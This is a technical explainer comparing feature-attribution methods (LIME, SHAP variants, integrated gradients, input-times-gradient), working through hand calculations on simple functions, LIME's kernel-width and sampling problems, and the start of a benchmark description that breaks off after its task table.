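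π = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) × k × (M − k) ]

Here C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from M. The weight is infinite for k = 0 and k = M, so the linear model must match the baseline output and the prediction exactly.

The two-feature case shows why this works. Matching the two extremes fixes φ₀ = v(∅) and φ₁ + φ₂ = v({1, 2}) − v(∅). The remaining two copies have equal weights, so the fit is best when it misses both by the same amount:

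v({1}) − φ₀ − φ₁ = v({2}) − φ₀ − φ₂

Solving these equations gives φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1, 2}) − v({2})], which is the Shapley formula for two features.

LIME fits the same kind of linear model but weights the copies very differently. The table compares the weight of one copy under each method for data with 20 features. The LIME weights are for its default binned version, in which "unchanged" means the feature stays in the same bin.

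| Unchanged features | LIME weight | Shapley kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | infinite |
| 19 | 0.96 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.000001 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.41 | infinite |

Only the ratios within a column matter. LIME's weights fall steadily with distance from x, whereas the Shapley kernel gives a copy with one unchanged feature as much weight as a copy with 19. In the middle row of the last column, the weight of each copy is tiny, but there are 184,756 ways to keep ten features out of 20, so together those copies weigh about a fifth as much as the 20 copies that keep only one.

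The weights change the coefficients even on the sickness score. Suppose LIME samples the four combinations of fever and cough equally often and uses its default kernel width. It gives each symptom a coefficient of about 0.13 instead of 1, and its linear model predicts a score of 3.2 for the patient, whose actual score is 2. A very narrow kernel would move the coefficients toward −3, the amount each symptom changes the score when the other is already present, and a very wide kernel would move them toward 1. The sign of LIME's coefficients therefore depends on the kernel width, while KernelSHAP has no width to set.

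KernelSHAP's results also depend on its settings for sampling and feature selection. With 20 features there are about a million combinations, so the software samples them. By default, it uses 2M + 2,048 samples for M features. Since version 0.47 it has selected ten features by default, as LIME does. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) points out that this kind of regularization biases the estimates. Sampling the Shapley formula directly avoids the bias but needs thousands of model evaluations as the number of features grows.

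### DeepExplainer

For neural networks, the SHAP library offers a faster approximation called DeepExplainer. It builds on DeepLIFT, which runs the network on both the input and a baseline and compares the two at every unit. Where backpropagation would use a unit's slope, DeepLIFT uses the ratio of the change in the unit's output to the change in its input:

[ g(z) − g(z′) ] / (z − z′)

Here g is the unit's function, and z and z′ are the values it receives for the input and the baseline. In the two-guarantor example, the ReLU receives 1 at the baseline and −1 at the input, so its output falls from 1 to 0 and the ratio is ½. Passing this ratio back through the network gives each guarantor ½, whereas passing back the slope at the input would give each zero.

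DeepExplainer repeats the calculation for each background row and averages the results. According to the SHAP documentation, the scores sum to the prediction minus the average output over the background data. The documentation recommends about 100 to 1,000 rows. The error in this average shrinks with the square root of the number of rows, but the computing time grows in proportion to the number of rows.

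Even when averaged over more rows, the scores can differ from the exact Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee derive exact values for simple components, such as a linear layer or a single ReLU, and then chain them together as if the whole network were linear. For example, a network can compute the credit limit, which is the minimum of x₁ and x₂, as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At (1, 3), with a single background row of zeros, the chained rules give x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0, whereas the Shapley values are ½ each.

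Sundararajan and colleagues also object that DeepLIFT can produce different scores for two networks that compute the same function but have different internal layouts. Gradients do not depend on the layout, so integrated gradients don't either. Ancona and colleagues interpret DeepLIFT as a fast approximation to integrated gradients and found that the two correlated very highly on most networks. The approximation failed in networks that multiply internal signals together, where DeepLIFT no longer satisfies completeness.

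"SHAP" in a benchmark's results table may refer to any of these algorithms. In Katakam's comparison, it refers to DeepExplainer with 200 background rows.

### When the methods agree

On a linear model, all three methods agree, provided they use the same baseline and SHAP does not use the conditional option.

Input-times-gradient and integrated gradients also agree on one large class of nonlinear models. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, consider ReLU networks without bias terms, which are the constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums. Doubling the input of such a network doubles its output. More generally,

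f(tx) = t f(x) for every t ≥ 0

Differentiating both sides with respect to x_i and dividing by t shows that the slope at tx equals the slope at x. The slopes are therefore constant along the line from zero to the input, so their average is the slope at the input. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero is therefore identical to input-times-gradient, so input-times-gradient also satisfies completeness.

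Both failures of input-times-gradient described above depend on a constant (a bias), which is the 1 in the saturated network and the 10 in the threshold. Hesse and colleagues propose removing the biases so that input-times-gradient, which needs only one gradient, gives the same scores as integrated gradients. They report that this reduced accuracy surprisingly little in two application areas. A network without biases can still be strongly nonlinear, and its Shapley values can differ from the gradient scores. For example, the credit-limit network x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has no biases, but at (1, 3) both gradient methods give (1, 0), while the Shapley values are (½, ½).

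### Cost

The table shows how much computation each explanation takes at Katakam's settings and how long each method took on the linear task, which has 1,000 test examples.

| Method | Work per explanation | Time per dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Input-times-gradient | 1 gradient | 0.01 s |
| Integrated gradients | 50 gradients | 2 s |
| LIME | 1,000 altered copies | 15 s |
| SHAP (DeepExplainer) | 200 background rows | 33 s |

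The slowest method here takes about a thirtieth of a second per explanation, so speed should rarely decide which one to use for a small network. Running time matters more for larger models and for the exact Shapley formula. With 20 features and 200 background rows, KernelSHAP's default settings use 2,088 feature combinations, which require over 400,000 model predictions for a single explanation. The exact formula would require about 210 million predictions. The 2019 paper on approximating Shapley values puts the practical limit for exact computation at 20 to 25 features.

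KernelSHAP and LIME need only the model's predictions, so they work on any model. The gradient methods need slopes, so they are useless for a standard decision tree. The tree's output is constant except where it jumps, so every slope is zero or undefined.

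## What does each method return for a line, a curve, a product and an exclusive-or?

The table compares the methods on four functions small enough to work out by hand, where the differences are easiest to see. It lists the score of a before the score of b. The baseline is zero unless a row mentions background data. All four functions output zero at that baseline, so scores that satisfy completeness must add up to the output in the first row.

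| | Line: 3a − 2b at (1, 2) | Curve: a² at 2 | Product: ab² at (2, 3) | Exclusive-or: a + b − 2ab at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | −1 | 4 | 18 | 0 |
| LIME slopes, vanishing neighborhood | 3, −2 | 4 | 9, 12 | −1, −1 |
| LIME slopes × inputs | 3, −4 | 8 | 18, 36 | −1, −1 |
| Input-times-gradient | 3, −4 | 8 | 18, 36 | −1, −1 |
| Integrated gradients | 3, −4 | 4 | 6, 12 | 0, 0 |
| SHAP, zero baseline | 3, −4 | 4 | 9, 9 | 0, 0 |
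| SHAP, background data | 3, −4 | 3 | 10, 8 | −0.25, −0.25 |

For the line, the curve and the product, the background values come independently from a standard normal distribution. For exclusive-or, the background data contain the four combinations of 0 and 1 equally often.

The LIME rows assume raw features and a neighborhood that shrinks to nothing around the input, which is far from what the default settings do. In that limit LIME returns the model's slopes. Close to x, a smooth function satisfies

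f(z) = f(x) + Σ ∂f/∂x_i (z_i − x_i) + R(z)

If all the samples lie within a distance h of x, the remainder R is at most a constant times h², while the linear part varies in proportion to h. The surrogate can fit everything except R, so R shifts its coefficients by at most a constant times h²/h = h, which goes to zero with h. On the curve, for example, the straight line through the points at 2 and 2 + h has a slope of 4 + h. This argument assumes a fit without a ridge penalty, because a fixed penalty would eventually outweigh the shrinking errors and push the coefficients to zero.

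Multiplying these slopes by the inputs gives input-times-gradient, so the two rows are identical. In this limit, LIME is a slow way to compute a gradient and is useful mainly when the model's gradient isn't available.

### The line

The slopes of 3a − 2b are 3 and −2 everywhere. At (1, 2), input-times-gradient multiplies them by 1 and 2, which gives 3 and −4. Integrated gradients averages the slopes, which are constant, so it gets the same result. SHAP does too, because adding a raises the output by 3 and adding b lowers it by 4, whether or not the other input is present.

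The same reasoning proves agreement for any linear function and any baseline x′. The slope in x_i is a constant β_i, so input-times-gradient, measured from the baseline, and integrated gradients both give β_i(x_i − x′_i). For SHAP, take any group S of the other features. When feature i joins the group, all the other terms cancel:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = β_i (x_i − x′_i)

The Shapley weights are shares of the possible orderings, so they sum to 1 and the weighted average is again β_i(x_i − x′_i). With background data, x′_i becomes the mean of feature i over the background rows. LIME's raw coefficients are the slopes β_i, so multiplying them by x_i − x′_i gives the same scores.

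The proof does not cover SHAP with the conditional option. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, fitted a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features, and the conditional option still gave non-zero scores to the other seven. They also describe an extreme case in which the software estimates each conditional average from the training rows that match the patient exactly on the fixed features, and no other patient shares any of these values. Fixing a single feature then leaves only the patient's own row, so whichever feature comes first in an ordering receives the whole difference from the average prediction. Averaged over all orderings, all ten features get equal scores, whatever the model's coefficients.

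### The curve

At a = 2, the function a² has an output of 4 and a slope of 4, so input-times-gradient returns 8, twice the output. The slope at the input is too steep to represent the whole climb from the baseline, where the curve starts out flat. Integrated gradients averages the slope 2a along the way:

2 × ∫₀¹ 2(2t) dt = 2 × 2 = 4

SHAP with a zero baseline gives f(2) − f(0) = 4, because the function has only one feature, which receives the whole change in output. LIME's raw slope is also 4, but only by coincidence, since at a = 3 the slope is 6 and the output is 9.

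For any power aᵏ, input-times-gradient returns k times the output. It therefore gives too much credit to features whose effect steepens and too little to features whose effect levels off. For the income term 6√a from the earlier loan example, k is ½, so the method would credit income with only half of its contribution.

With background data, SHAP averages the scores from all the possible baselines z:

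average of (4 − z²) = 4 − 1 = 3

The background values average 0, but their squares average 1, so SHAP compares the output of 4 with an average output of 1. An input of a = 1 would score 0, and an input of a = 0 would score −1 because its output is below average.

*Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) points out that integrated gradients and single-baseline SHAP agree on every smooth additive function. Each feature's slope depends only on that feature, so integrating it gives f_i(x_i) − f_i(x′_i), the change in the feature's own shape function. SHAP gives the same number because the other features' terms cancel, as they did for the line.

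Such scores also account correctly for the removal of any group of features. Ancona and colleagues showed that one score per feature is too few for a nonlinear model, but this result is limited to models whose features interact. Their proof starts from two features whose joint removal changes the output by more or less than the sum of the changes from removing each one alone. Without interactions no such pair exists, so one score per feature can still be enough for a curved function.

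Feng and colleagues also simulated 10,000 noisy examples from a sum of five single-feature functions and fitted ReLU networks to them. The two methods agree exactly on the original formula. They differed slightly at the 100 points tested on the fitted networks, which need not be exactly additive.

### The product

Suppose a box has height a = 2 and a square base of side b = 3, so its volume is ab² = 18. The slope of the volume is b² = 9 with respect to the height and 2ab = 12 with respect to the side. Input-times-gradient therefore attributes 18 to the height and 36 to the side. These attributions add up to 54, three times the volume.

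Integrated gradients grows the box from nothing, with height 2t and side 3t:

height: 2 × ∫₀¹ (3t)² dt = 2 × 3 = 6

side: 3 × ∫₀¹ 2(2t)(3t) dt = 3 × 4 = 12

SHAP adds the box's height and base one at a time. The volume is zero until both are present, so whichever is added second contributes all 18. Each comes second in half of the orderings, so SHAP assigns 9 to each.

With standard normal background data, the ranking of the features reverses. Some background lengths are negative, which is impossible for a real box but valid in the formula. If only the height is present, the average output is 2, because the squared background sides average 1. If only the side is present, the average output is zero, because the background heights average zero. The height adds 2 when it comes first and 18 when it comes second, an average of 10. The side adds 0 when it comes first and 16 when it comes second,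 an average of 8.

How far integrated gradients and single-baseline SHAP disagree also depends on the baseline. Feng and colleagues give formulas for both methods with any baseline (a′, b′). Subtracting one from the other shows that SHAP gives the height more credit than integrated gradients by

(a − a′)(b − b′)² / 6

The SHAP and integrated gradients scores for each feature differ by 3 with a zero baseline but by only 0.67 with a baseline of (1, 1), where SHAP gives 5 and 12 and integrated gradients gives 4.33 and 12.67. This helps explain why Feng and colleagues found modest differences in a second simulation, which included the term 0.5x₃x₄². Their baseline was the middle of the data, and no feature value was more than 1.5 away from it, so this term could separate the scores by at most 0.28. They conclude that users can choose between the methods by convenience, and they favor SHAP because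 it also works on decision trees. The choice matters more when the baseline is far from the data than it did in their simulation.

### The rule for monomials

The product is an example of a monomial, a constant times powers of the features:

f(x) = c × x₁^m₁ × x₂^m₂ × … × x_n^m_n

Let M be the sum of the exponents and k the number of features with an exponent above zero. Differentiating with respect to x_i brings down the exponent m_i and removes one factor of x_i, which multiplying by x_i restores. Input-times-gradient is therefore

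x_i × ∂f/∂x_i = m_i f(x)

For integrated gradients with a zero baseline, replace x by tx. This multiplies f by t^M and its slopes by t^(M−1), so

IG_i = ∫₀¹ m_i t^(M−1) f(x) dt = (m_i / M) f(x)

For SHAP, the product stays at zero until all k features are present, so the last feature added gets credit for all of f(x). Each feature is last in 1/k of the orderings, so each scores f(x)/k. For the box, where the exponents are 1 and 2, input-times-gradient gives 18 and 36, integrated gradients gives 6 and 12, and SHAP gives 9 and 9.

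*Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023), which studies how attribution methods distribute the joint effects of features, gives this derivation of the integrated-gradients rule. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) reaches the same rules for integrated gradients and Shapley values.

On a single monomial of degree M, input-times-gradient is M times integrated gradients, so the two methods rank the features in the same order. In a sum of monomials with different values of M, the rankings can differ. For a³ + 2b at (1, 1), the terms contribute 1 and 2. Integrated gradients and SHAP return these contributions, but input-times-gradient returns 3 and 2, which ranks a above b.

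Input-times-gradient can satisfy completeness for nonlinear models, contrary to Sarpong and Commey's claim that it does so only for linear ones. Two exceptions are ReLU networks without biases and monomials whose exponents sum to 1, such as √(ab). When a and b are positive, each receives half of the output.

It is debatable whether credit should follow the exponents. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider the product x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, with both features equal to 2. SHAP splits the output equally, which they find unsophisticated, while integrated gradients gives x₁ 100/101 of it, which seems to them much more equitable. One argument for SHAP's equal split is that setting either feature to zero removes the entire output.

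The exponents also depend on how someone recorded the data. If the volume model received the area of the base, 9, instead of its side, the function would be height times area. Integrated gradients would then give 9 to each feature, instead of 6 to the height and 12 to the side. SHAP would give 9 and 9 in both versions, because it only runs the model on actual and baseline values, and those describe the same boxes either way. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn list invariance to linear changes of unit, such as Celsius to Fahrenheit, among the properties that characterize integrated gradients. That invariance doesn't extend to squares or logarithms, and analysts often have to choose between a quantity such as income and its logarithm.

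Integrated gradients is linear in f, so its scores for a sum of functions are the sums of its scores for each function. The rule for monomials therefore determines its scores for every polynomial. *Distributing Synergy Functions* extends the rule to functions with a Taylor series, which writes a function as a possibly infinite sum of monomials centered at the baseline. On these functions, integrated gradients is the only linear method that follows the rule and whose scores for the partial sums approach its scores for the full function as terms are added. ReLU networks have no such series at their kinks.

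### Exclusive-or

For the exclusive-or at (1, 1), the rule gives a and b scores of 0. Each receives 1 from its own term and −1 from its half of the product term's −2. SHAP with a zero baseline also gives 0 for both. In either ordering, the first feature raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second brings it back to 0, so each feature's score is the average of +1 and −1.

Feng and colleagues prove that integrated gradients and single-baseline SHAP always agree on a plain product of features. Because both methods are linear, they also agree on sums of such products. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) credits the observation to a 2011 paper by Sun and Sundararajan. The result does not cover the box, because one of its features is squared.

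The scores 0 and 0 satisfy completeness because the output is zero at both the input and the baseline. A model that always outputs zero would get the same scores, but here switching off either feature alone changes the output from 0 to 1. Suppose a bank decided loans by the rule from the earlier example, which combines gender with income above $50,000. An applicant with both features "on" would conclude from these scores that neither mattered, although changing either one would have reversed the decision.

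The scores 0 and 0 also meet the three fairness conditions of Deng and colleagues, which require a method to credit each feature with all of its independent effect, to share each joint effect only among the features that produce it, and to share it completely. Each feature gets +1 for its independent effect and −1 for its half of the joint effect of −2, and a single score per feature can show only the total, 0.

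For the exclusive-or a + b − 2ab at a = b = 1, input-times-gradient returns −1 for each feature. These scores violate completeness, but they do show that both features matter. With one feature fixed, the function is a straight line in the other, so slope times value is exactly the effect of that other feature alone. The output is 0 with that feature and would be 1 without it.

But this success depends on which formula represents exclusive-or. The function (a − b)² matches exclusive-or on all four combinations of 0 and 1, but its slopes at (1, 1) are zero, so input-times-gradient gives 0 and 0. The function a + b − 2a²b also matches on all four. By the monomial rule, integrated gradients gives a the score 1 − 4/3 = −1/3 and b the score 1 − 2/3 = +1/3, as if the two features had opposite effects. If the training data contain only zeros and ones, they don't determine which of these functions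 a network learns. SHAP with a zero baseline gives 0 and 0 for all three, because it runs the model only on zeros and ones, where the functions agree.

Background data bring both features back into view. SHAP's score is the average over the four possible baselines:

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Score of a | Score of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
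| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The scores sum to −0.5, the difference between the output and its average. With a single baseline at the mean, (½, ½), SHAP and integrated gradients both give each feature −0.25. Standardizing the features first, as Katakam does, therefore avoids the zeros here.

Even these scores do not show that the features interact. The linear model 1 − a/2 − b/2 also outputs 0 at (1, 1), averages 0.5 over the four combinations, and gives each feature a score of −0.25. Switching off both features would raise the linear model's output to 1 but leave exclusive-or's output at 0. As Butler, Feng and Djurić point out in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025), attributions alone cannot reveal an interaction. Distinguishing the two models requires a separate interaction score for the pair of features.

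## Why does a local linear surrogate fail on nonlinear functions?

The hand calculations for LIME assumed a neighborhood that shrinks to zero width, where the surrogate's coefficients equal the model's slopes. The software uses a much wider neighborhood. The width matters on a nonlinear function because the slope changes from place to place, while a linear surrogate has only one slope per feature.

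*OptiLIME* (2020) illustrates this with the curve x·sin(x) + 10. Suppose the sample weights form a bell curve centered on x = 1.5. If the bell is very narrow, the fitted line has nearly the same slope as the curve at x = 1.5, which is +1.10. With a standard deviation of 1, the line is almost flat, with a slope of 0.06, and with a standard deviation of 1.5, the slope is −0.37. Each line is the best fit to its own neighborhood, but the width of the neighborhood determines whether the output appears to rise or fall as x increases.

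### The width dilemma

A linear surrogate fitted over a wide neighborhood averages slopes that may differ or cancel. *Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022) describes a classifier with a band of class 1 between two regions of class 0. LIME's scores hardly depend on the kernel width deep inside an outer region, but near the edge of the band they differ strongly between small and large widths. A narrow neighborhood there covers only the near edge, where the probability of class 1 rises steeply, while a wide one also covers the far edge, where the probability falls again.

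With a narrow neighborhood, the surrogate avoids the cancellation but returns the gradient, which has its own problems. *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (2026) warns that the gradients of nonlinear models can be noisy and can change sharply when the input changes slightly. In a ReLU network, for example, the slope jumps at every kink. The same paper notes that averaging gradients can cancel opposite signs, so neither a very narrow nor a very wide neighborhood is safe. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues point out in *S-LIME* (2022) that the narrow limit is useless for tree models because every slope becomes zero.

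### How local is the default?

With binning off, the standardized samples follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and LIME weights each by exp(−d²/(2k²)), where d is the distance from x and k is the kernel width. For a single feature, the density of the samples times their weight is proportional to

exp(−z²/2) × exp(−(z − x)²/(2k²))

Completing the square shows that this is another normal curve, with

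center = x / (1 + k²) and variance = k² / (1 + k²)

In their first analysis of LIME, Garreau and von Luxburg generalize this formula to any training mean and variance. The weighted samples behave like ordinary samples from this second curve.

The default width is 0.75√D, so k² = 0.5625D. With two features, k² is 1.125 and the center lies 47% of the way from the mean to x. With 20 features, k² is 11.25, the center lies 8% of the way, and the variance is 0.92, almost the same as the training data's. LIME then fits its "local" model to nearly the entire training distribution.

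The fitted slope follows from the usual least-squares formula, the covariance of the feature and the output divided by the variance of the feature. For a normal curve, integrating by parts turns this into an average slope:

slope for feature i = average of (zᵢ − centerᵢ) f(z) / variance = average of ∂f/∂zᵢ

LIME therefore returns the model's slope averaged over the neighborhood. The table shows results for unlimited samples and the default width. Features that do not appear in a function are pure noise.

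| Function and input | True slopes | LIME, 2 features | LIME, 20 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3a − 2b, anywhere | 3, −2 | 3, −2 | 3, −2 |
| ab at (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 0.47, 0.47 | 0.08, 0.08 |
| a² at 1 | 2 | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| ab² at (2, 3) | 9, 12 | 2.52, 2.66 | 0.98, 0.08 |
| a³ at 0 | 0 | 1.59 | 2.76 |

LIME recovers the slope of a linear term because that slope is the same everywhere. The slope of ab with respect to a is b, so LIME estimates it as the average b in the neighborhood, which equals b at the neighborhood's center. With 20 features, this estimate is smaller than the true slope by a factor of 1 + k² = 12.25. The slope of a² shrinks by the same factor. LIME therefore distorts the relative slopes in any function that combines linear and quadratic terms. In Katakam's class score x₂x₃ + x₄, for example, the true slopes are equal when all three features equal 1, but LIME would give x₄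 a slope about 12 times as large as the others.

The last two rows show that LIME does not always shrink all slopes by the same factor. For ab², the volume of the box in the earlier example, the true slope is larger for b than for a, but with 20 features LIME's slope for a is twelve times its slope for b. For a³ at zero, the true slope is zero, but LIME gives a steep slope that reflects the surrounding data.

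The 20-feature results are much worse than the two-feature results only because of 18 added columns that don't affect the function's output. Each one widens the default kernel and moves its center toward the mean.

The surrogate also fails to reproduce the prediction it is supposed to explain. For ab at (1, 1) with 20 features, the best linear fit predicts 0.16, while the model outputs 1. In experiments on classification and regression models, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, found that LIME's surrogate systematically failed to match the model's output at the explained input. They suggest that this partly helps LIME on the usual measure of fit, because a surrogate that need not match that output has more freedom to fit the other samples.

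### Sampling error against a shrunken signal

So far the number of samples has been unlimited. With n samples, a coefficient's typical error is about

(spread of the part of the output that the line cannot explain) / (spread of the feature × √n)

For ab, the unexplained part is the product of a's and b's distances from the center. With 20 features, both distances have a spread close to 1, and Katakam used 1,000 samples, so each noise feature's coefficient is off by about 1/√1000, or 0.03. The coefficients for a and b are off by about 0.05.

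An error of 0.03 would be small relative to a slope of 1, but the fitted slopes of a and b are only 0.08 each, and there are 18 noise features. Suppose every feature of the input equals 1 and LIME keeps all 20 features. The noise features then receive about 72% of the total attribution on average, although the model does not use them. With the library's default of 5,000 samples, their share falls to 54%. Reducing it to 10% would take over 500,000 samples, and the coefficients of a and b would still be one-twelfth of their correct size.

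A narrower kernel strengthens the signal but wastes samples. Let c = 1/(1 + k²), the share of the way from the mean to x at which the center lies. Then n weighted samples carry about as much information as

n × (1 − c²)^(D/2) × exp(−|x|² c² / (1 + c))

equally weighted ones, where |x| is the distance of x from the mean. The next table applies this to ab, with 5,000 samples and the same 20-feature input.

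| Kernel width | Slope for a (true value 1) | Equivalent number of equally weighted samples | Typical error of a noise coefficient | Noise mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 4,990 | 0.014 | 83% |
| 3.35 (default) | 0.08 | 4,130 | 0.013 | 54% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1,710 | 0.017 | 39% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 10 | too few samples | too few samples |

At a width of 1, LIME has to estimate 20 slopes and a constant from the equivalent of ten samples. The 4,999 random samples have a combined weight of about 0.03. The explained input has a weight of 1, and the ridge penalty is also 1, so the penalty dominates and pushes the coefficients toward zero.

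Gaudel and colleagues observed this collapse when they used LIME, with binning off, to explain a random forest trained on wine data. At a width of 0.1, every coefficient was zero because almost all the weight was on the wine being explained. For the two wines they examined most closely, the surrogate explained at most 60% of the variance in the forest's predictions at any width they tried, and increasing the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the ranking of the features.

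*Green LIME* (2025) describes the same conflict. A strongly nonlinear model needs a small width, but then many of the samples get a weight barely above zero, and running the model on them wastes time. The table suggests that a width of 2 would suit this function better than the default, but a user who needs LIME does not know the function. In the simulation in *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024), smaller widths also recovered the true structure more clearly, but the paper notes that there is no widely accepted rule for choosing the width when that structure is unknown.

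### Binned features

Katakam's paper lists "continuous features" among its LIME settings but does not state whether binning was off, so it may have used the default binned version. That version is even less local, since a sample that shares no bin with x still gets 41% of the full weight.

Binning does help with curves. Suppose the training data follow a standard normal distribution. LIME's samples then have an average square of about 2.06 in each of the two outer bins and 0.13 in each of the two inner ones. For a² and an input in an outer bin, the coefficient is

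2.06 − (2.06 + 0.13 + 0.13)/3 = 1.29

For an input in an inner bin, the coefficient is −1.29. This negative sign and the positive sign for an outer bin are both right if we read the coefficient as a contribution relative to typical data. Neither the kernel width nor the number of features affects the result. Raw LIME gives a² almost no weight because it fits a single line to both arms of the parabola, where the slopes cancel. Binning avoids this by separating the arms from the middle.

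The product ab fares much worse. By the result for products in Garreau and von Luxburg's second paper, a's coefficient is the difference that a's bin makes to the average of a, times the weighted average of b over all the samples. If b is in the top bin, its samples there average 1.38. The other three bins pull the weighted average back toward zero, because each mismatch costs a sample so little weight. With w for the weight factor of one mismatch, the weighted average of b is

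1.38 × (1 − w) / (1 + 3w), where w = exp(−0.889/D)

This is 12% of 1.38 with two features and 1.1% with 20. If a is also in the top bin, its coefficient with 20 features is 0.028, about 1/45 of the coefficient for a². The typical error of a noise coefficient is 0.036 with 5,000 samples and 0.08 with 1,000, so the interaction is too small to distinguish from noise.

Exclusive-or shows the same problem with yes-or-no features. At (1, 1) the local effect of each feature is −1, but a's effect is +1 in the samples where b is off, and those samples have nearly as much weight as the ones where b is on. If both values are equally common, LIME's coefficient is

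−(1 − w) / (1 + w)

which is −0.22 with two features and −0.02 with 20. With 1,000 samples the typical error is 0.03, so the explanation could easily have the wrong sign.

*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) gives LIME's two limits for such on-or-off features without a ridge penalty. As the width goes to infinity, LIME returns the Banzhaf value, a feature's effect averaged equally over all combinations of the other features. For exclusive-or, this is zero. As the width goes to zero, LIME returns the effect of removing one feature while keeping all the others, which here is −1. In practice, the software does not reach the second limit. In Garreau and von Luxburg's wine experiment, the coefficients dropped to zero at tiny widths because hardly any samples had enough weight to offset the penalty.

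### Curvature

These results have a common explanation in the second-order Taylor term. Near x, a smooth function is approximately

f(x + t) ≈ f(x) + g · t + ½ tᵀHt

where g is the gradient at x and H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives. A linear surrogate can match the first two terms. The third, the curvature term, causes two separate problems.

One is that the slope is wrong if the neighborhood is not centered on x. Averaged over raw LIME's neighborhood, the slopes of a quadratic function are

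g − (1 − c) Hx

For ab, Hx is (b, a), which is also the gradient, so with 20 features LIME subtracts 92% of the true slope. If the samples were centered on x, this error would vanish, and the slopes of ab and a² would be exactly right at any kernel width. Curvature makes the slope too steep on one side of x and too shallow on the other, and in a symmetric neighborhood the two errors cancel. The worst shrinkage in the tables therefore comes more from where LIME fits its line than from its use of a line. The `sample_around_instance` option centers raw samples on x, but higher derivatives can still make the slope wrong. With 20 features, for example, it would give sin(a) at zero a slope of 0.63 instead of 1.

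The other problem is misfit, which remains wherever the neighborhood is centered. In a normally distributed neighborhood with variance s², curvature adds ½‖H‖²s⁴ to the variance that no linear fit can explain, where ‖H‖² is the sum of the squared second derivatives. This unexplained variance also causes the sampling error calculated above. For ab under the default settings with 20 features, the best possible linear fit explains only 1.4% of the variance in the neighborhood.

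Poor fits are common on real models too. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) trained networks of increasing depth on several benchmark datasets. With three or more hidden layers, the R² of LIME's linear surrogate often fell below 0.2. They conclude that linear models are fundamentally incapable of approximating such networks. However, a neighborhood that is too wide would also produce a low R², and any smooth function is nearly linear at a small enough scale. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) found that LIME at its default neighborhood width had a larger local error than a nonlinear surrogate. But the two methods sampled differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of linearity.

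Shrinking the neighborhood reduces the misfit, but with many features this is extremely expensive. Chen, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *LAMP*, fit linear surrogates to the answers of language models and estimate the mean squared error for a neighborhood of radius δ as

‖H‖²δ⁴/36 + σ²/(nδ^D)

where σ² is the variance of the residuals. The first term is the cost of curvature, and the second is sampling noise, which grows as fewer samples fall inside the neighborhood. The radius with the smallest total error is

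δ* = (9Dσ² / (n‖H‖²))^(1/(4 + D))

The best radius shrinks as curvature or the number of samples increases, but the exponent makes this effect weak when D is large. Halving the best radius takes 64 times as many samples with two features and about 17 million (2²⁴) times as many with 20.

### Saturated probabilities

By default, LIME explains a classifier's probability, which adds another nonlinearity. Katakam reports that the networks in all three synthetic tests were 98% to 99% confident on average. The gradient methods in that comparison explained logits rather than probabilities.

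When the model is highly confident, a narrow neighborhood is nearly useless because the probability barely changes within it. Correct predictions on the linear task have an average probability of 0.992. In a two-class model, the slope of the probability equals the slope of the logit times p(1 − p), which is 0.008 at that average, so the probability's slopes would be under 1% of the logit's. In a wide neighborhood, the probability resembles a step, flat almost everywhere and steep only at the boundary between classes. LIME's average slope then comes almost entirely from samples near the boundary, which may be far from x.

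If the logit is linear and there are two classes, this has little effect on the ranking of features. At any point, the probability's slope for each feature is the logit's slope times the same p(1 − p), so averaging shrinks all the coefficients by a common factor. With three or more classes, a class's probability depends on its logit relative to the others, so a feature that raises all the logits equally gets a coefficient of zero.

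When features interact, saturation makes the sampling problem worse. Suppose the logit is a large multiple of ab, so that the probability is practically 1 when a and b have the same sign and 0 when they differ, which is exclusive-or applied to the signs. With 20 features and an input where all of them equal 1, raw LIME's slope for a is 0.028, and the typical error of a noise coefficient with 1,000 samples is 0.018. When the model outputs ab itself, the slope is 0.08 and the error is 0.03. Saturation shrinks the slope more than the error, so the noise features' share of the attribution rises from 72% to about 81%.

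## What happened when the methods were run on linear, sparse nonlinear and interaction data?

The earlier calculations used functions with known formulas, but in practice users explain trained networks. Katakam ran LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients, input-times-gradient and a new method called AGOP-IxG on networks trained on three constructed tasks. LIME almost tied with the new method for first place on the linear task but came last on both nonlinear tasks.

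### The tasks

Each dataset has 5,000 examples with 20 features, x₀ to x₁₉. To label each example, Katakam computes three class scores, adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to each, and picks the class with the highest noisy score.

| Task | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | weighted sum of x₀ to x₄ | weighted sum of x₀ to x₄ | weighted sum of x₀ to x₄ |
| Sparse nonlinear | sin(x₀) + x₁² | x₂x₃ + x₄ | cos(x₀ + x₁) + x₃² |
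| Interaction | x₀x₁ + x₂ | x₃x₄ + x₅ | x₀x₃ + x₁x₄ |

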